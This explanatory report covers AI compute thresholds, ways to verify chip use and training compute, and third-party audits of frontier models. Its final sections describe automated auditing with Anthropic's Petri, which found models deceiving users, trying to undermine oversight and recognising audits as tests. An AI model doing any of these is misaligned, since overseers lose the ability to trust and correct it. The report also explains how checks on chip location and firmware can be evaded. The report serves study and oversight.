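EU law uses two compute thresholds. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that a draft had proposed 10^22. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which triggers the duties on systemic risk.

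California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The law's heaviest duties apply only if the developer of such a model also has annual revenue above $500 million. With its synthetic data counted, the invented model would be just above the EU's threshold but at only about a ninth of California's.

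The Commission treats a company that further trains another company's model as the provider of a new model if the further training uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an original that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 2 × 10^25. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company can't find out or estimate its training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For the model above, that is a sixth of the limit that would apply if the company knew or could estimate the figure.

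The one-third rule applies only to companies other than the original developer. When the original developer continues training, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new computation to the total. The Commission expects that few modifications currently meet the one-third test. Yet a small amount of extra training can change a model considerably. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute.

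The EU's main threshold, 10^25 FLOP, may also be out of date. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed it at three dates up to August 2026, with estimates ranging from 25 to 2,007. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 so that officials could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission hadn't committed to doing so, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

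Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Officials need to raise it as training runs grow if they want to find the most advanced models of the day, but lower it if they want to find every model above a fixed level of ability, because better algorithms let developers reach that level with less computation. The European Commission says it doesn't interpret "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level, which favours raising the threshold. But a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen is still dangerous after newer models surpass it.

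Mistakes in counting training compute now have legal consequences. The European Commission's powers to inspect models and fine their providers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Erben and colleagues suggest several checks on the figures companies report. Officials could investigate if a company's two estimates disagree, or if its model performs unusually well for the amount of computation reported. Cloud companies could share records of how much computing a customer used, though this may require new legal powers. Those records, along with protection for whistleblowers, would also help officials find undeclared training runs. Developers can make such runs harder to detect by spreading training over many sites. Chips that recorded their own work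 could make the count less dependent on trust, if their records proved reliable.

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

The 6 × parameters × tokens formula worked well when nearly all the computation went into pre-training, the initial phase, when a model learns to predict text. Later training often added little. Erben and colleagues estimate that for Llama 3.1 405B, one form of later training, on example answers, took only about 1% as much computation as pre-training. But for DeepSeek's R1, later training took about 20% of the total computation.

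Much of that newer work is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. The developer has to run the model to produce the attempts before training the model on them. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself the board game Go. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while updating the model on that move took about 10^11. A count that covered only the updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

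Regulators can deal with this by counting the attempts as well. Erben and colleagues would include AlphaGo Zero's searches because they fed directly into that system's training. The Commission's general rule, that a company should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, leads to the same result. Reinforcement learning makes the total harder to calculate, but it needn't make the threshold meaningless.

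A more serious problem is inference, the computation a model uses after training to answer a question or carry out a task. The tests by the UK's AI Security Institute showed that a model can complete much longer cybersecurity tasks with a larger token budget, although its training compute stays the same.

Adding inference to the legal total wouldn't solve this. For the invented model, the 50 million tokens in the institute's larger budget take about 10^19 FLOP, roughly a millionth of its training compute, so the extra tokens that allow a much longer attack would barely change the total. If regulators instead counted everything the model did for all its users, the total would mainly measure how popular the model was. It could also soon exceed the model's training compute. With 10 million users who each used a million tokens a month, that would take less than five months.

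*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU threshold, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice all leave out inference. In the paper's hypothetical example, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in one that can make many attempts or reason for longer. The second model would then be far below the EU threshold. The real gap probably varies a great deal between tasks. Extra attempts help most when the user can easily recognise a correct answer, as when testing whether a password works.

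Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference directly. Commercial technology for 15 of them is already in use, but he judges none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. People can also run openly released models on their own machines, where a cloud company cannot observe or stop them.

### A first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds don't claim that compute measures danger. The Frontier Model Forum says it would prefer thresholds based on capabilities, and treats compute as one possible trigger for testing a model directly. Ansari accepts compute as a way to screen models, but not as a complete system of regulation. On this view, compute is only needed to identify the models that deserve a closer look, and it can be used this way before anyone pays for a test.

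The AI Act partly works this way. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception because it isn't among the most advanced, using evidence such as actual or predicted benchmark scores. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the company and doesn't accept safeguards as a reason for exemption. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

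This second route is essential because distillation and heavy use of inference both produce capable models with low training compute counts. The Commission can designate such a model only after somebody notices it, so the regulator still needs to test a sample of models below the threshold.

The right threshold also depends on what a company must do after crossing it. If crossing it meant only a short, cheap test, regulators could set it low and tolerate many false alarms. In the EU, crossing it brings the full set of duties on systemic risk, so every false alarm creates a lot of unnecessary work. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 partly because officials can't properly examine hundreds of models. But with a higher threshold, regulators would lose early notice of models between 10^25 and 10^26. A regulator could still require a notice and a few test results at 10^25, and reserve the heavier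 duties for models that do badly on the tests or exceed 10^26.

### Counting the company instead

Many disputes over counting arise because the law attaches duties to a single model, but developers reuse data, teacher models and code across projects and release several variants of the same base model. Casper and colleagues note that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead, since two variants can differ by only a little fine-tuning. They don't work out how such a rule would operate.

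One method would add up all the computation a company uses to develop AI in a year. Suppose it carries out five training runs of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each. None crosses the EU's threshold, but together they come to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Officials wouldn't have to decide which run a synthetic dataset belonged to, and a teacher model's training would count once, in the year it took place. Discarded runs would also count. Officials could roughly check the total against the company's electricity and cloud bills.

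A threshold based on spending could work in a similar way. For individual models, Casper and colleagues already recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the duties. A developer could stay under the compute threshold by paying people to write data, which needs no computation, instead of generating it with a model, but the extra spending would bring it closer to the cost threshold. Switching from human-written to machine-generated data would reduce spending but use more compute.

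A company-level rule suits duties that concern the whole organisation, such as protecting whistleblowers or securing model weights against theft. It is less useful for deciding which model to test. It could cover a large firm that uses most of its computing for weather forecasts and miss a small one that distils a single dangerous model. Companies might divide the work between subsidiaries or partners, so the law would have to count affiliated businesses together. California's revenue test counts affiliates this way, but it applies only after one of the developer's models has used more than 10^26 operations in training. A wealthy company that kept every model just below that threshold would avoid the law's heaviest duties, however much computation it used in total.

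## Can chips and data centres prove what they were used for?

Officials have little way to check the amount of compute a company reports. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, the regulator must either take its word or start an investigation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the UK, and found that none included an independent technical way to verify reported compute.

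The developer could prove its figure by handing over its code, training data and weights, but these are its most valuable secrets. A government would be even less willing to hand them to a rival government. Both would prefer to prove a single fact, such as "this model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train", and reveal nothing else. That requires evidence of where the chips are, what they ran and how much computation they did.

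### Where are the chips?

A chip registry is the simplest starting point. The manufacturer gives every advanced AI chip a unique identity, and the registry records who bought it, which data centre houses it and when it is destroyed. This is practical because few factories can make the chips. Ansari cites a 2023 count of fewer than two dozen for the more advanced generations. But the registry becomes inaccurate as soon as somebody secretly moves a chip, so officials need a way to check it.

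A delay-based location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret stored in its hardware, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, to make sure the right chip answered, and measures how long the reply took.

The chip's distance from the server can then be at most

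speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Suppose a company says a chip is in Singapore, and a server there receives a signed reply from it in 4 milliseconds. Light travels 1,200 km in that time, so the chip is at most 600 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply, however good its connection. A smuggler can add delay to make a chip look farther away, but can't make it look nearer. A slow reply may only reflect network congestion, so the server should repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

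Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund report that developers have also built prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chip. Both want Congress to require location checks, but there is other evidence that the method is practical. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who say Alphabet already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way.

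The private key is the weak point. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location. A smuggler could install the key in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would respond promptly while the chip was being used in Shenzhen. The smuggler could also leave the chip disconnected. With a registry, officials would at least know that the chip had stopped responding and could visit its last known address, though some of the chips they checked on would only have broken down.

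### Chip-location law and Nvidia

In early December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make chipmakers track advanced AI processors and notify the government if they suspect any have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. As drafted, it would allow tracking by facility inspections, sworn company statements, or signals from the chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that signals are the hardest to evade, and that a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology also found them the cheapest.

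The chip industry's main argument against the bill was technical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a physicist and Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said to him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

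Political support for the bill grew in November, during a scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating for suspected chip smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate had already included the bill in its version of the annual defence package. Foster said the scandal won over more of his colleagues.

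The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or "inventory monitoring" for chips sent abroad, so the rule's strength will depend on what the department accepts as monitoring. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval the bill needed agreed to put it in the final package. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century.

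Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced its own requirement for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. They must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which covers more than 100,000 chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a worldwide total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so the software covers roughly 0.5% of them.

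TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on each server collects operating data and sends it to an Nvidia service. On the two newest generations of chips, the program also checks cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia has not said when the requirement to use the program takes effect or exactly how it will verify locations during audits. It also plans physical inspections but has announced no penalties for customers who refuse to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

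Even a perfect location check wouldn't show who was using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without importing any hardware, and a Commerce Department rule that took effect in November has only begun to restrict this. The check also wouldn't show whether the customer was forecasting the weather or training a frontier model.

### What is a chip running?

Attestation from a trusted execution environment can provide evidence about the program on a chip. Nvidia's H100 can already produce it, as Ansari describes. The manufacturer fuses secret keys into the chip at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The chip then issues a signed report on its own state, and a protected part of the server's main processor verifies the report. An outsider can compare that state with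 the expected one using a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the program changes.

This could allow a regulator with secret test questions to evaluate a developer's secret model. The two sides would agree on a program that loads the questions and the weights, runs the test and outputs only the score. The chip would run the program in its protected environment and sign a statement containing the score, along with hashes of the program and the weights. Neither side would see the other's secrets. But the developer could submit a weaker model than the one it sells. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the tested weights match those in use.

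Attesting to a whole training run is much harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that the protected environments on AI chips did not yet support jobs that used several chips at once. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Frontier training uses thousands of chips, and a verifier would need evidence from all of them. An attestation that a chip ran one program also doesn't show what the chip did at other times.

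Existing protections are also weakest against the chip's owner. Cloud companies use them to protect customers' data from other customers and from the companies' own staff. Ansari notes that the designers of these protections generally don't try to defend against sophisticated physical attacks. A cloud company has little reason to take its own chips apart in a laboratory, but a government hiding a weapons project might have reason to. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, a protected environment on ordinary processors, with less effort than that.

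*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common attack on the startup check. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the voltage just as the chip verifies the signature. If the chip isn't protected against this, the check can wrongly succeed. The paper also describes early work by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on using trusted execution environments to keep a credible record of how a developer trained a model. The companies' software runs on the ordinary processors that manage the AI chips, so it needs no new hardware but depends on the security those processors already have.

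### Rerunning a sample of the work

Recomputation relies less on the developer's chips because somebody else repeats part of the work on different ones. Ansari traces the method to a technique called proof-of-learning, which the researcher Shavit later adapted for regulation:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and records which data it used between snapshots.
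2. It gives the checker a hash of each snapshot, so that it can't secretly change the record later.
3. The checker picks some segments at random. (A segment is the training between two consecutive snapshots.)
4. For each one, the checker starts from the earlier snapshot, repeats the declared training and compares the result with the later snapshot.

If a share f of the segments is false and the checker reruns n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

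1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the segments are false, 60 checks have a 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. A longer run doesn't require more checks. If the invented model's training had 10,000 segments, 60 checks would repeat 0.6% of it, or 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Smaller frauds are harder to find. With 1% of the segments false, it takes about 300 checks to reach the same 95% chance. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, 60 checks have a 0.6% chance of finding it.

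The formula assumes that the developer can't predict or influence the selection, and that every rerun of a false segment exposes it. But even an honest rerun may give a slightly different result, because computers round numbers and may add them up in a different order. The checker therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a developer could design a false segment to stay within that tolerance. If a rerun exposed a false segment only half the time, the chance of detecting the fraud with 60 checks would fall from 95% to 78%.

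Most importantly, the checker can only sample work that the developer has declared. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest combining reruns with compute accounting. A data centre would record what all its chips did and show that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden training run.

For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and its records cover 6.9 million of them. After 60 clean reruns, the checker can be about 95% confident that no more than 5% of the declared work is false. If all segments take the same time, that leaves up to 345,000 falsely declared chip-hours, plus the 300,000 that the records don't cover. At the speed assumed for the invented model, those 645,000 chip-hours could provide about 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. But eleven such data centres could exceed the threshold by training one model together.

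Rerunning also creates a secrecy problem, because it requires the code, data and weights for the chosen segments. It has to be done in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A zero-knowledge proof, which mathematically proves a statement without revealing the information behind it, would avoid the need to share them. However, Shavit considered such proofs too inefficient for large training runs, and his own protocols still needed work to make them secure and efficient.

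### A signed receipt for each computation

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, trusted chip called a guarantee processor. Everything that entered or left the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could inspect, encrypt and sign it.

In a simplified version, the guarantee processor would attach a signed record to each new set of weights. The record would identify the inputs and the output and give the amount of computation used. The next device would verify the record, continue the training and add its own computation to the total.

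The devices must avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose two devices start from a model whose receipt shows 100 units of computation. Each does 10 more units, and they merge their results. Their receipts show 110 units each, but the total is 120 rather than 220, because both receipts include the same first 100. So the receipts must record where each result came from. When training ends, the guarantee processors could combine the records into a single claim that training used less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number or the model's design.

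If somebody tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the private key that signs these claims. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne explain that claims about past work don't need such drastic protection, since it is enough that tampering with many devices would leave marks for inspectors to find. But a government that no longer wanted to keep a promise about future training could openly break the seals and carry on, unless breaking them destroyed the chips.

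Nobody knows yet what a finished system would cost. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an extra cost of 1–2% would be acceptable in typical cases, 5% if a regulation required the system, and 20% if leaders strongly supported it. For a data centre costing $1 billion, that would be $10–20 million, $50 million or $200 million. These figures are design targets. The system might also slow training, because all data would pass through the guarantee processor. Ansari found no published work on how large the slowdown would be.

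The time needed depends on how the new parts get into data centres. According to Petrie and Aarne, adding them to all leading chip designs might take one to four years. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

Adding parts to existing machines would be faster. One option is to replace the network card, which connects the chips to one another, with a secure version. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that one flexHEG design could probably be ready to retrofit to existing chips in less than two years, assuming somebody pays for the work. That estimate covers design and testing but not installation. In April 2026 Ansari still classed flexHEGs as needing research and development.

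A more limited proposal is on-chip metering, in which the AI chip counts its own operations. The H100 already does this for debugging, but a dishonest owner may be able to alter the counts through the firmware. Another design would scatter 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that blocks this small would have room for proper defences against physical attack. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop metering, and that wide deployment would take another four years.

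### What is ready now?

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness, based on published research. The main ones are:

| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage and billing records | Ready | Don't cover privately owned chips or work split between providers |
| Power monitoring | Ready for rough detection | Can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing |
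| Physical inspection | Ready | Takes many people and isn't continuous |
| Classifying workloads from usage patterns | Ready if the operator cooperates | Untested against deliberate disguise |
| Chip registries and software location checks | Near-term | Stolen keys and disconnected chips |
| Attestation of training | Needs research | Large clusters and physical attacks |
| Proof of training | Needs research | No provably secure and efficient protocol |
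| On-chip metering and flexHEGs | Needs research | No finished, tamper-resistant system |
| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative | No prototype |

The mechanisms that are ready mostly monitor chips from the outside. In one project, software used data on power use, network traffic and chip activity to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody in that test was trying to evade detection. A developer could also avoid detection by splitting its work between providers. According to Ansari, one analysis found that training the language model BLOOM, which took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory pass as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each.

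These tools may be good enough for a national regulator, which can demand records from cloud companies, send inspectors, protect whistleblowers and fine companies that lie. A developer that operates openly in the country has a lot to lose if officials catch it breaking the rules. Rival governments have no court or police force above them, so they need much better evidence. The mechanisms that Ansari considers most important for a treaty, such as metering and proof of training, are also the least developed.

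### Hidden data centres

None of these mechanisms can verify work on a chip that officials don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an international agreement into three tasks: preventing violations in monitored data centres, keeping new chips under control, and finding hidden chips. They conclude that the third task would fail first as the computing needed for a violation falls.

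Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed assumed for the invented model, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU's threshold in 29 days and California's in less than ten months. A secret data centre just below that size could therefore train a model that both laws aim to cover.

Koopmanschap and Barten also cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch's catalogue of data centres covers only large facilities and accounts for 15% of the world total. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Most are probably in ordinary commercial use, but a small share of them would be enough to fill a secret data centre.

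The best reply is to track the chips rather than search for buildings. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, only three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. If officials registered every new chip at the factory, they would have to search only for chips made before registration began, which would become less useful for frontier work over several years. But better algorithms let developers do more with old chips, and China is trying to build its own advanced chip industry. Registration would therefore be most effective if it started soon, while few companies can make the chips.

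### Trust in the chip's maker

A signed statement from a chip is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip. If Nvidia kept copies of the keys it puts into its chips, it could forge their signed statements, and so could a spy agency that stole the copies or forced Nvidia to hand them over. China would have little reason to trust a signed statement from an American chip about a secret American project, and the United States would have the same problem with a Chinese chip.

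Petrie and colleagues would reduce this problem by making the guarantee processor open source, so that experts from any country could study its design. Inspectors would also need to check that the factory had built the published design. They could cut open a random sample of chips and apply the same formula as for recomputation. If somebody had altered 5% of the chips, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. The inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration, and they might miss a subtle change to the original design that was present in every chip, however many they opened.

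Ansari argues that the protection doesn't have to be perfect, because even a state with excellent laboratories would find it impractical to open and modify thousands of chips one at a time. He considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing more dangerous, since one change could affect a whole production run. For attacks on individual chips, he thinks it is enough that tampering would probably leave evidence, as in nuclear inspections.

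Trust is also a problem for location checks, which need much less new hardware. Chinese officials warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to a report republished by Vietnam Star. Nvidia has also opposed backdoors and remote "kill switches", arguing that hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* argues that a delay-based check requires neither, and suggests that Nvidia's real concern is losing its foreign customers' trust.

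The reply is technically correct, since a chip can respond to a timed query without giving anybody the power to turn it off. An earlier draft of the Chip Security Act also prohibited mechanisms that could disable chips without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. But foreign buyers also have to consider what Congress might require later. Foster plans to propose a bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before going online. A government could then shut down chips by withholding their licences, which creates much more potential for abuse than a simple location check.

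The parties to a treaty could share control of the technology. Petrie and colleagues suggest that changes to the guarantee processors' rules could require approval from a group of governments, so that no single country could secretly add restrictions. The same group could run the landmark servers. The Chip Security Act offers foreign governments no such role, because it enforces American export controls. It may lead companies to build useful tracking technology, but China is unlikely to accept that technology as neutral.

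### Does more assurance expose more secrets?

Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension. A location check reveals roughly where a chip is, and usage records can reveal when a company is training a large model. Rerunning a computation reveals its code and data too. During the nuclear test ban talks, the Soviet government feared that inspectors would spy. Inspectors in a data centre might similarly learn things of great commercial and military value.

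Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, install cameras and interview the staff, and governments could arrange this now if they were willing. Much of the research on attestation and flexHEGs would therefore reduce the number of secrets exposed during verification, rather than make verification possible for the first time. This reduction could still determine whether governments reach an agreement, since a government might accept a signed total from its chips but refuse to let foreign experts near its models.

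Some methods provide useful assurance without inspectors seeing the work itself. For example, Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry users' questions and the chips' answers, but not the large volumes of data that chips normally exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access to the cables and networking equipment, but not to the code, data or weights.

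Training methods that need less communication could weaken this check. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and that one project synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. Those models are far smaller than the largest ones, and it isn't clear whether developers could train frontier models this way. If they can, inspectors would have to tighten the limit until it also interfered with legitimate use, or ask for more information about what the chips were doing.

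## What would make outside audits of AI models cheaper?

Hardware records could show how much computation went into a model, but not whether the model is safe to release or whether its developer follows its own safety rules. Checking those things requires an outsider to examine both the model and the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how auditors could use the company's unpublished information to verify its claims about safety and security, and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

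Brundage used to do policy research at OpenAI. He launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent audits (Fortune, 2026). Several of his co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they could benefit from the demand that an audit rule would create.

### What an auditor checks

Suppose a developer claims its chatbot won't help anybody make a nerve agent. A tester sends the chatbot dangerous requests and reports how often it refuses. An auditor also finds out whether customers use the version the tester examined, whether the safety filter is on for all of them, who approved the release, and what the company's own tests found. To do this, the auditor reads release checklists, incident reports and records of decisions, then interviews staff to learn whether the company does what its documents describe.

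Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an accurate test can still mislead people about a company. An auditor may examine a well-protected public chatbot while employees use a riskier model that outsiders don't know about. The company may loosen a filter or connect a new tool a week after the test. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may still help with it as part of an agent that links many small steps. A company with a well-protected public service may also secure its model weights poorly, and a thief who stole them could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

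Auditors want records of how a company divides its computing power among projects. Unexplained use may mean that the company has an undeclared model, or that managers don't know what their staff are running.

Audits take skilled people. At an assumed $100 an hour, five auditors working for 20 days would cost $80,000, and ten working for six months would cost about $1 million. A large developer can easily afford either sum, as it can the cost of running tests, and probably worries more about leaked secrets and a delayed release. Lower fees would mainly help regulators, smaller developers, and anyone who wants to repeat an audit after every update.

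### Three levels of access

An auditor's conclusions depend heavily on what the developer lets them see. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't explain what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

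| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries to several versions, including one without safety training; the model's written reasoning; a switch to turn filters off | System prompt, outline of the training data, safeguards, and assertions about internal tests | Can show that a dangerous ability or an obvious weakness exists, but gives only basic assurance if the tests find nothing |
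| AL2 (grey-box) | Further training on the auditor's own data; probabilities of output tokens; the filters' responses | Detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | Gives a better estimate of the most the model can do and of how well its safeguards resist attack |
| AL3 (white-box) | All internal activity, the signals that adjust the weights in training, and the filters themselves | Full internal test reports and transcripts; detailed make-up of the training data | Probably gives the most accurate results, and allows a search for hidden behaviour, but can't prove that there is none |

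At AL1, a failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because the auditor may have asked the wrong questions.

Deeper access can also reduce the computation an audit needs. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An auditor with AL1 access would have to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An auditor with AL2 access can submit the question and answer together and, in a single pass through the model, read the probability it assigns to each token of the answer. If the answer has five tokens, each with a 25% probability, the whole answer has a probability of 0.25^5, or about one in 1,000. But this covers only one exact wording, so the auditor would still need ordinary queries to find dangerous answers that nobody had thought of.

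Charnock and colleagues note that, under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A week is long enough to run existing tests, but rarely long enough to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. But a longer audit takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The developer may also change the model during the audit, so the results would apply to a version that nobody will use.

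Some of the information at AL1 is only as reliable as the company that provides it. For example, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. An auditor with AL3 access could read those results to check this.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues considered AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. They also matched the three levels to three standards in the EU code, but conceded that the European Commission could interpret the code differently.

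### Using one model to question another

Auditors can automate much of the work of testing how a model behaves. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool that uses three models:

1. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as a scenario in which a financial adviser's AI finds out that its employer plans to mislead clients.
2. An "auditor" model plays the user, invents the files and tools the scenario needs, and talks to the target model. If an approach fails, it can rewind the conversation and try another.
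3. A "judge" model scores the conversation on 36 qualities, such as whether the target deceived the user.
4. The researcher reads the conversations with the most worrying scores.

Anthropic used Petri to test 14 models with 111 instructions. Five models each acted as the auditor with each instruction, producing 555 conversations per target. The same five models then judged every conversation, giving 2,775 scores per target. At 15 minutes per conversation, one person would need about 139 hours to read those for a single target. The tests brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with harmful requests.

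Petri also makes tests faster to build. Anthropic's researchers spent more than an afternoon on an experiment testing whether models rely on their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. Recreating it with Petri took about 15 minutes. This comparison overstates the time saved, because the researchers already knew what the experiment should look like.

The experiment helps show how far auditors can trust a model's written reasoning. The auditor model gave the target a true-or-false question, altered the target's reasoning to imply the opposite answer, and asked it to answer again from the altered reasoning. If the answer stayed the same, the target hadn't relied on the reasoning. This happened more often on easier questions. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that chain-of-thought monitorability had declined, meaning that written reasoning had become a less useful guide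 to what a model was doing. Auditors can still treat an incriminating passage as a strong lead, but innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence and may become weaker still with newer models.

The judge's scores are also imperfect. When Anthropic had the same judge score conversations twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated several of OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did, which suggests a bias towards its own model family. Anthropic warns that a judge may miss subtle misconduct and flag harmless behaviour. It also warns that the scores are useful for comparing models but rarely mean much on their own. A legal limit such as "no more than 0.2 for deception" would therefore make little sense. Anthropic advises researchers to read a sample of the conversations themselves.

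Models can sometimes recognise audit scenarios as tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote the instructions and added a filter that makes the auditor model revise implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But *Petri 2.0* made the opportunities for misconduct less obvious, and some target models overlooked them, so those runs tested less than before.

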